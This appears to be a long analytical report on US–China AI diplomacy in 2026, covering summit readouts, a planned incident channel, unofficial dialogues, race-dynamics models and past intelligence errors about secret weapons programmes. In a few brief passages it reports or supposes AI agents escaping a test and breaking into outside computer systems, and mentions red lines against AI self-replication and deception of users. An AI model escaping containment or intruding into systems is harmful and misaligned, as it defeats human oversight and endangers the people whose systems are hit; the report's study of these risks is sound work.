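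Greer's remark and the fact sheet conflict less than they seem to. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) also described exchanges on AI during those trade consultations. By Friday, the officials involved may no longer have thought of the channel as new. A Chinese reader who saw only Greer's words could still conclude that the Americans thought the channel unimportant.

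The foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave reporters a longer Chinese account on 26 September. In Xinhua's report, AI came near the end, after the fentanyl trade, two pandas for Zoo Atlanta and the Iranian nuclear programme. Wang said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and to work together to prevent misuse of the technology. He also said both presidents thought the countries should "leverage respective strengths rather than guard against each other". That wording sounds much more like a Chinese complaint about export controls than like anything in Trump's policy. The account did not mention the incident channel, although Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had announced it a few hours earlier.

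The leaders remained far apart on the larger question of rules for AI. Mills reported that Trump intended to "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but it quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What came out of the Shenzhen summit

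Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The accounts of this meeting differ much more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a joint agreement on minimum safety guardrails, and said Trump had discussed superintelligence with Xi without defining it. BigGo is a weak source for a diplomatic agreement. The official Chinese account in English, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi proposed that the two countries "should" communicate and coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

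On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. His reason, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), was that regulation could harm innovation. Trump could oppose global rules and still accept a few limits with China, so this does not rule out an agreement on guardrails. But such an agreement is hard to believe in when it appears in neither the Chinese record nor Trump's public position.

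Xinhua's Chinese-language readout is fuller than its English one. In the Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Trump proposes more cooperation in farm products, energy and 超级智能, a literal translation of "super intelligence". The term is also the Chinese title of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that might escape human control. Xi's own remarks in the same text use the ordinary word for AI. A Chinese reader who had not followed Trump's change of vocabulary would read his proposal as an offer to cooperate on superintelligence. Xinhua left the proposal out of its English version, so an American who relied on that version would not know Trump had made it.

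The most important claim about Shenzhen came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first promise, but it might not break the second if a general had ordered the attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

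Xinhua mentioned no military agreement in either language. Chinese readouts are brief, so an omission would normally mean little, but this one may mean more because Beijing did publish the statement on nuclear weapons in 2024. The leaders may have agreed to something that China preferred to keep quiet, or Bessent may have taken Xi's familiar line about human control and applied it to armies. The second seems somewhat more likely, since it needs only one generous interpretation by an official presenting the trip as a success. Either way, Americans who read Bessent and Chinese who read Xinhua now have different ideas of what their countries have promised.

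### Has the dialogue met?

The word "next" in the September texts suggests an earlier exchange, probably the talks on AI during that month's trade consultations. Reporters nevertheless treated the first meeting of the dialogue as still to come. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when it would be and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, Mao Ning suggested asking the Chinese department responsible, which she did not name. The Foreign Ministry may not have been in charge, because the 2026 talks grew out of trade negotiations, unlike the Geneva talks, where it had led the Chinese side. An American could still easily take her answer for evasion.

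On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Neither Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen summit two days later nor Bessent's reported remarks to CNBC mention a session. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised exchange might simply be the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue so far consists of the two presidents discussing AI for part of an hour.

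The trade talks left a much clearer record. The September summit also put a joint Board of Trade into operation, and China's Commerce Ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and would soon convene a working group on agriculture. The Chinese government was evidently willing to publicise a new body once it had met. This makes it more likely that the AI dialogue had not held a formal session by then, though the two sides could have met privately.

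The dialogue's agenda is clearer than its timetable. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported from Bessent's New York speech that the two sides planned to share testing methods and create a direct line for serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him in more detail. He expected officials to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Another aim was to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Chinese officials have confirmed the dialogue but not this list. Xinhua's Japanese service reported that on 28 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said only that China was willing to keep communicating through the dialogue and similar frameworks, and stressed the central role of the United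 Nations.

The incident channel is even less clear. An American official compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would report. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

### What unofficial meetings have achieved

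Scientists and former officials have met more regularly than governments. Brookings and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. As part of it, specialists from both countries wrote a glossary of AI terms. That was an achievement, given that in 2026 the two governments could not agree in public on what to call the technology.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023 to discuss the risks of AI. The participants kept the meetings confidential, which probably let them speak more freely but also meant that few other people learned anything from them.

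The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, its participants, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, agreed on red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval or helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Six months later, China's internet regulator warned of similar dangers in its safety framework. The timing suggests that the dialogue may have influenced the framework, but Chinese officials could have taken these ideas from many other places.

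These meetings have given scientists in the two countries a shared list of dangers and people they can call, but they have not bound any government or laboratory. The people who attend tend to be worried about AI already, so an American who attends may come home with too hopeful a view of Chinese policy.

### Which gaps talks can close

Talks are best at clearing up differences over words. Officials who meet regularly could quickly settle whether 超级智能 means superintelligence or just AI, and what counts as a major military operation. They could also publish one text in both languages, which would have prevented most of the confusion after Shenzhen.

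A working incident channel could help with accidents. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Chinese government would see an attack coming from American machines and would have to guess the motive. A quick message could explain what had happened and how to stop it, but someone would have to answer and then believe it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary.

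Each side can share its methods for checking whether a model deceives its users without handing over the model itself. Tests of hacking ability are harder to share, because the results would show a rival what the other side's best unreleased model can do, and the methods might help the rival build a similar model.

Dialogue of this kind cannot settle whether a hidden programme exists, because a government would deny having one whether or not it did. Officials would need inspections or technical evidence, such as measurements of chips and electricity, and neither government has announced anything like that as part of the dialogue. Diplomats also cannot reveal what their leaders will decide in five years' time, since those leaders may not know themselves.

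Some of the other gaps can be closed without negotiations. Beijing could restore foreign libraries' access to CNKI's closed collections, and Washington could again pay for public translations of the Chinese press.

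## Why does missing information turn into belief in the worst case?

Talks cannot settle whether a hidden AI programme exists, so officials have to judge how likely one is from the evidence they have, which is often only the other side's silence. Silence is usually weak evidence, but officials can reach alarming conclusions from it if they underestimate how often governments with nothing to hide stay quiet. Officials may also have good reasons to prepare for a programme that probably does not exist, and their preparations can alarm the other side.

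### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It compares how often the evidence would appear if a suspicion were true with how often it would appear if it were false. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China has a secret AGI programme, then notes that Beijing has said nothing about one. A government with such a programme would almost certainly keep quiet, say 95 per cent of the time. But a government without one might keep quiet 80 per cent of the time, because it says little about most things.

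In 10,000 such cases, 500 governments would have a programme, and 475 of them would be silent. The other 9,500 would have none, and 7,600 of them would be silent. Of the 8,075 silent governments, 475 would have a programme, which is 5.9 per cent. The silence therefore raises the analyst's estimate from 5 per cent to about 6.

A colleague starts from the same 5 per cent probability but believes that only 19 per cent of governments with nothing to hide would keep quiet, which makes silence five times more likely when there is a secret. For this colleague, silence raises the probability to about 21 per cent. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how often innocent governments keep quiet. They could investigate this by checking how much Chinese ministries publish about ordinary projects.

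Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and plans as the analyst does, can easily lead to the higher figure. An American laboratory that said nothing for a year would look odd, and an analyst who expects the same openness from a Chinese ministry will find its normal silence suspicious. Mirror-imaging can also raise the starting figure, as it may have done in Aschenbrenner's forecast of an all-out Chinese effort.

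Another mistake is to count the same silence many times. If the first analyst treated each month of silence as fresh evidence, the probability would reach 29 per cent after a year. But a ministry that said nothing in January will probably say nothing in February for the same reason, so the later months add very little evidence. And if silence makes a secret programme slightly more likely, a detailed public account of China's AI work should make one less likely, so an analyst who dismisses every such account as a cover story is ignoring evidence.

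A company's silence may be a little more revealing. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability. A public warning would help others defend themselves, but it might also reveal to a rival that the laboratory is ahead and prompt the rival to speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead have more to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. But outsiders cannot tell a laboratory that is hiding a discovery from one that has found nothing. In Ding's model, silence does not cause a rival to speed up if it would otherwise keep to its planned pace.

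### Preparing for something unlikely

An official who sees only a 6 per cent chance that China has a hidden programme may still be right to prepare for one. Suppose that such a programme would cost an unprepared United States $1 trillion, and that spending $20 billion on defences would halve the damage. Without the defences, the expected loss is 6 per cent of $1 trillion, or $60 billion. With them, it is $30 billion plus the $20 billion spent, so preparing lowers the expected total by $10 billion.

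Building the defences would also be the better choice at the original 5 per cent, so the silence made no difference to the decision. The estimate of the damage matters far more. If the damage were $500 billion, the same defences would cost more than they saved. If it were permanent domination by a rival, almost any probability would seem to justify almost any spending. The same reasoning applies to other disasters, such as losing control of an AI built in a hurry, so the calculation has to include those too.

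A government can prepare for a danger without believing it is real, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. But it is hard to ask a legislature for $20 billion while admitting that the danger is probably not real. Officials may be tempted to leave out the 6 per cent, and their audience may then judge the strength of the evidence by the size of the budget.

The calculation also assumed that China would not react. If American preparations doubled the probability of a Chinese programme to 12 per cent, the expected damage would return to $60 billion, even after the United States had spent $20 billion on defences.

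### The security dilemma and the value of a denial

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. In the classic account, *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe, even if nobody intends to attack. Cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when each side expects the other to cooperate, when defence is easier than attack, and when outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

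The last of these conditions is hard to meet with AI. Anthropic's Mythos found software flaws so that the software's owners could repair them, but the same ability would help an attacker exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is used for defence or attack. It is less clear whether AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether very advanced AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or whether countermeasures would defeat it. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

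*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why governments often do not solve this problem by telling each other the truth. War is destructive, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger can expect 70 from a war and the weaker 10, so both would be better off with any deal that gives the stronger between 70 and 90. But if each state privately believes that it has the 80 per cent chance, each will want at least 70, and no division of 100 can satisfy both.

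The two states could compare their strength, but each has reasons to misrepresent it. A weak state may bluff to get better terms, and a strong one may hide an advantage so that its rival cannot counter it. In AI, a government that is behind might exaggerate its progress to deter pressure, while one that is ahead might hide it to avoid sanctions and spies. A rival therefore learns little from a denial. It would learn more from an offer to let foreign inspectors count chips, since a government with something to hide would find that offer much harder to make.

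Fearon also described a problem that better information cannot solve. A state that is about to become much stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it won't use its strength later, so a rival may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, treats this as the greater danger. If so, full openness about a programme that was close to superintelligence could frighten a rival more than silence would.

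### Why the errors lean towards alarm

There are reasons to expect analysts to overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them, so their mistakes may not cancel out. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites earlier work by Jervis on the tendency of states to be too pessimistic about why a rival is arming. Officials also have more to fear from missing a real programme, which may lead to an inquiry, than from warning of an imaginary one, which they can usually defend as wise caution.

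Interest groups can add to the bias through threat inflation. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that groups such as armed services and industries may gain much from an aggressive policy, while the burden is spread thinly over everyone else. These groups often know more than the public about the supposed threat, so their exaggerations are hard to check. They can also trade support with one another, which may produce a policy more extreme than any of them wanted.

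Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to the technology industry's lobbying over China, though they think some of the people involved probably believe what they say. The resemblance is only partial, because company heads know more than most officials about what AI can do, but not necessarily about what the Chinese government is doing. Snyder's argument therefore applies better to claims about how powerful AI will soon be than to claims about secret Chinese sites.

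### How more information can raise the danger

Better information can make a race more dangerous, even though it has mostly seemed helpful so far. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed this with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The higher µ is, the more the result depends on capability and the less a team gains by taking risks.

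A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, it does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the follower has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the follower would gain by overtaking it. The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a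 maximum of 1. Here that is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

The model compares this public information with two other conditions. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. Under no information, a team does not know even that, which can happen when nobody knows how hard the technology will be to build. Solving the model for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

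| What each team knows | High capability limit, maximum enmity (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | Low capability limit, moderate enmity (µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

(The 78 per cent comes from applying the paper's rule for choosing safety. Its printed formula for the total risk in that case contains a slip.)

In the middle column, the teams are safest when they know nothing and least safe when they know everything. For example, two strong teams might have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the leader expects to win easily, chooses a safety level of 0.95 and runs a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If the capabilities are public, the leader sees a rival just 0.1 behind and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90 per cent. With capabilities of 1.5 and 0.3, public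 information lowers the risk instead. The leader sees that it can choose complete safety and still win, whereas with private information it would have run a 25 per cent risk.

Public information is thus dangerous when the teams are close and helpful when they are far apart. Private information is most dangerous when both teams are weak, but when µ is high, the teams are more likely to be close together than both weak. When µ and enmity are both low, as in the right-hand column, public information can be safer than private information. Having no information is safest in both columns, but governments cannot realistically give up what they know about themselves.

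### What changes when luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this by adding luck. They use the term "decisiveness" for how strongly a small advantage in performance affects the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, for example, a team wins about 65 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 6 and about 99 per cent of the time at 50.

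Teams are less tempted to cut corners when doing so only slightly improves their chance of winning. Public information then becomes safer than private information, because weak teams still learn that they are far behind, while close rivals feel less pressure. In one simulation with high enmity, public information was more dangerous only when decisiveness was above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps most in the early stages of a technology, when progress is uncertain, and can do harm near the end of a race. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can increase risk by making a race seem more decisive than it is. Their historical examples, including the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, illustrate the model without testing it.

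In both models the teams choose only once, so they cannot make an agreement and then watch whether the others keep it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race between two firms, either of which can stop for good. If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind, and its rival's continued work can still cause a disaster. When detection is slow enough, it can be rational for both to race until disaster comes. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best internal models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

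Faster detection does not always help, though. When the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* finds that this temptation can destroy an agreement to stop early, but that even faster detection can restore it.

### Do the models fit the United States and China?

The models reach different conclusions about openness partly because they deal with different kinds of information. Knowing a rival's exact capability can make a close race worse, while knowing whether the rival has kept a promise to slow down usually makes restraint easier. A government could therefore favour inspections of large training runs without wanting anyone to publish the test scores of its best unreleased model.

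The danger of openness also depends on whether a small lead decides the outcome. In the commercial contest it apparently does not, since open-weight models have been catching up with the scores of closed ones within months. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of AGI. People who expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage are assuming that even a small lead would decide the race. Public knowledge of a close contest would be most dangerous in that case. If they are wrong, openness looks much better.

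In the models, each competitor chooses its own level of safety. That describes a company better than a government, which can set rules and buy AI but does not usually decide how carefully OpenAI or DeepSeek tests a model. The real race also has more than two competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ at 2 and maximum enmity, five teams with no information face a 60 per cent risk of disaster, while two teams face none. Enmity also varies between competitors. Anthropic might much prefer losing to Google over losing to a Chinese company, and Alibaba may care more about beating ByteDance than about beating anyone in California.

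The two countries also don't have equal access to information about each other's AI models. In the race models, all competitors know how much cutting safety raises the risk, but real developers disagree about this, and the most optimistic may take the greatest risks without realising it.

The models also leave out false beliefs. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that knew it was 0.5 ahead could choose complete safety. If it believed a rumour that a secret programme had brought its rival to within 0.1, it would cut its safety level to 0.2 and needlessly accept an 80 per cent risk of disaster. Correct information would make this race much safer. The warning about too much information applies to rivals who really are close, so it is no reason to leave exaggerated fears uncorrected.

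### Could talk of a race create one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of a race to AGI could become self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues agree that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely accepted. This is a hypothesis, and its plausibility depends on what each side thinks it would gain by racing.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how supporters of racing see the choice. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4, and the one left behind gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so talk could not change the outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because racing also brings shared dangers, such as war or loss of control. If those dangers cut the value of racing alone to 2.5, for example, each country would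 prefer to hold back if it expected the other to hold back, and to race if it expected the other to race. The result would depend on these expectations, so speeches could matter a great deal.

Some evidence suggests that news about a competitor can change plans quickly. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a similar pressure in a game where people chose between safe and unsafe development, and found that players who fell behind became more willing to take risks. But rumours of a specific result and a real deficit in a game both differ from a politician's claim that there is a race.

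A closer experiment would give some players a false report that their rival was racing and test whether they sped up. Outside the laboratory, the hypothesis predicts that Chinese leaders would move money and chips into AGI after American race talk intensified, and that internal documents would cite the talk as a reason. Researchers would have to rule out other causes, such as American chip controls or a striking new model that alarmed both governments. If countries outside the rivalry sped up at the same time, the technology would be the more likely cause.

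The evidence so far counts against the strongest version of the claim, that American race talk alone is enough to start a Chinese state race to AGI. After years of such talk, there is still no public sign of one. The talk could still matter if Chinese leaders came to fear AGI for other reasons and then had to guess whether the United States would hold back.

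## How accurate were past fears of hidden weapons programmes?

The analyst in the earlier calculation started from a 5 per cent chance that China had a secret AGI programme. History might provide a better figure, because governments have been guessing at each other's secret weapons for more than eighty years and the truth has sometimes come out. In five well-known cases, American estimates were badly wrong, though not always in the same direction.

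| Programme | Estimate at the time | What was true | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | June 1942: bombs could fall in 1943 | Small-scale research, mainly on reactors | Allied scientists who followed the armies into Europe |
| Soviet long-range missiles | August 1958: 500 possible by 1961 or 1962 | About four launchers in 1961 | Satellite photographs |
| Iraqi weapons of mass destruction | October 2002: chemical and biological weapons, and a revived nuclear programme | Old leftover munitions and no active programme | Inspections, then a search of the occupied country |
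| First Soviet atomic test | July 1948: most likely in mid-1953 | 29 August 1949 | Radioactive debris that an American aircraft collected |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1980s: some cheating on the 1972 treaty | A vast programme with tens of thousands of staff | Defectors in 1989 and 1992 |

### The false alarms

The 1942 warning came from Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory that worked on plutonium for the American bomb. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, Compton wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that its scientists were as capable as the Americans. He was right about that, but the German scientists thought a bomb would take far more effort than Germany could spare. Germany stopped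 giving the work priority at about the time the Americans sped up.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It had a spy at a German scientific publisher, could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. General Groves was not satisfied, and replied in January 1944 that reports of German uranium and the early interest of German scientists "must be explained away" before the Allies could disregard the danger.

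Groves sent a mission of scientists and intelligence officers, called Alsos, to follow the Allied armies. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists told the mission that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade. In November 1944 the mission found documents at Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, years later called this evidence "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time, according to Wellerstein, Goudsmit wanted further confirmation, and Groves apparently had some doubts until the Allies seized the remaining German laboratories and scientists in spring 1945.

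Fears of a "missile gap" began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The next year, American intelligence agencies estimated that Soviet industry could build 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians treated this judgement of capacity as a forecast, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

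American U-2 spy planes had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to show how many long-range missile launchers it had. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, gave much higher figures than the Army and Navy. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies still jointly estimated 50 to 100 launchers. By September they had studied more photographs from the new Corona satellites and cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

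After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors uncovered an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than American intelligence had suspected. American analysts did not want to miss another, and they later overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. The claims about biological weapons in their October 2002 estimate relied heavily on a defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile laboratories. The Americans knew his story mainly through German reports of his interviews. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the estimate's conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

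Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The following March, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran.

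### The programmes that analysts missed

American leaders disagreed widely about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. War on the Rocks reports that Groves predicted twenty years and President Truman thought it would never happen. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates came closer, but its forecasts became less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that in 1946 the office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it thought mid-1953 most likely, with mid-1950 the earliest possible date. It repeated this forecast five days before the Soviet test.

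The analysts based their assessment mainly on uranium supplies. The United States had a near-monopoly of rich ore, and pre-war geological surveys showed little in the Soviet Union. Western governments had also restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment. The analysts therefore believed the Soviet programme was contained, although Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals.

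Evidence against this belief arrived in the winter of 1946–47. A chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the factory was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. Shipping papers and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's account. That much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which suggested that the Soviet Union was building two large plutonium reactors. The analysts noted this, but decided that the Soviet Union had too little ore to support such a project.

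They also gave too little weight to Soviet espionage in the Manhattan Project and to the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. Steury's article is less reliable on Germany. Its passing claim that Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb contradicts what the Alsos mission found.

The Air Force had meanwhile begun flying aircraft with filters that could catch debris from a nuclear explosion. On 3 September 1949 one of them picked up radioactive traces between Japan and Alaska. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records, notes that this was the detection system's 112th alert and all the earlier ones had natural causes. Laboratories confirmed the test, but on 20 September the CIA's estimators, who had lost touch with this work, issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later.

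The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty had no provision for inspections, and the Soviets then expanded their work under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident and publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but they knew little about Biopreparat until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described a programme that had employed about 60,000 people.

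Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed that it continued in secret. Soviet officials used this supposed programme to justify their own. Alibek believed it existed until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no such programme.

### What separated the two groups

The large size of a weapons programme helped reveal it only when outsiders could observe its sites. Missile launchers of the 1950s needed large sites and rail lines, so satellite photographs were decisive once they existed. Biological weapons could be made in buildings that looked like vaccine factories. Soviet reactors were large, but they lay deep inside a closed country, and there were no satellites yet to photograph them. The Manhattan Project's size apparently did not reveal it to Germany either. Wellerstein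 (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, cautions that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence of what it knew, since German officials might have received good information and not believed it.

Analysts began with poor access in all five cases, so lack of access does not explain why they overestimated some programmes and underestimated others. They filled the gaps in their knowledge with different assumptions. Compton and believers in the missile gap assumed that a rival would do everything it could. The analysts who misjudged the Soviet bomb assumed that a shortage of ore would hold the Soviet Union back. Many Americans also found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union would invest heavily in biological weapons, which their own government had given up because it saw little military value in them.

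Defectors helped in some cases and misled in others. Pasechnik and Alibek had run parts of the programme they described, and other evidence confirmed the main points of their accounts. Curveball's story had much less independent support. The Bitterfeld engineer, who was not a defector, provided the best-documented reports of all, but they did not change the estimate because analysts had already decided what was possible.

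The estimators' own interests mostly pushed towards alarm. Compton's fears seem to have been sincere, but they also helped the case for speeding up his own project. Groves could use even a small chance of a German bomb to justify almost anything. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, which describes Cold War experts who advised the government and campaigned for arms control while working privately for weapons makers. Matias sees many parallels with today's arguments about AI. In the Soviet bomb case, the problem was apparently neglect more than self-interest. The CIA office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them solely about atomic energy.

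Analysts surprised by a rival's progress can also go from underestimating it to overestimating it. In October 1949, weeks after the Soviet test, American Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States. Burr writes that this was far from accurate, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951. Similarly, the underestimate of Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 contributed to the overestimate of 2002. If China unexpectedly released a model well ahead of every American one, analysts would probably overestimate what China did next.

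### Why these cases give no base rate

Three of the five cases were false alarms, but this does not mean that 60 per cent of such fears are false, because people remember these cases for their large mistakes and serious consequences. Correct estimates attract much less attention. In late September 1964, for example, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might soon test its first atomic bomb, and China did so on 16 October.

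The list also leaves out any programme that remains undiscovered, and historians cannot count those. They could reduce the first problem by collecting every suspicion that a government recorded, including the dull ones.

The cases also include both false alarms, which offer some evidence of how often suspicions are wrong, and missed programmes, which offer some evidence of how often real ones escape notice. Estimating the probability of a secret Chinese AGI programme would require evidence on both, and on how often governments start such programmes. The five cases are more useful as a list of mistakes to check for than as a basis for that estimate.

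### How far does nuclear history apply to AI?

In *Against historic normalization* (October 2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project misleads people because it comforts them. He says that people who are uncertain turn to history and find a story they already know ended well. They remember the brilliant scientists and the Allied victory more readily than Hiroshima, and they miss what is new.

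Tooze thinks AI differs from the Manhattan Project mainly in its economics. In a Financial Times column, Tooze describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-led industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of the private technology behind search engines and advertising and now depends on Wall Street. Tooze also notes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, which became possible only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Tooze's blog repeats a colleague's simpler point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

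Groves could hide the Manhattan Project's budget from most of Congress, but a company that borrows billions has to tell its lenders roughly what it is building. A government that paid for a secret project directly would have no lenders to inform, so Tooze's argument is better evidence about American companies than about the US or Chinese government.

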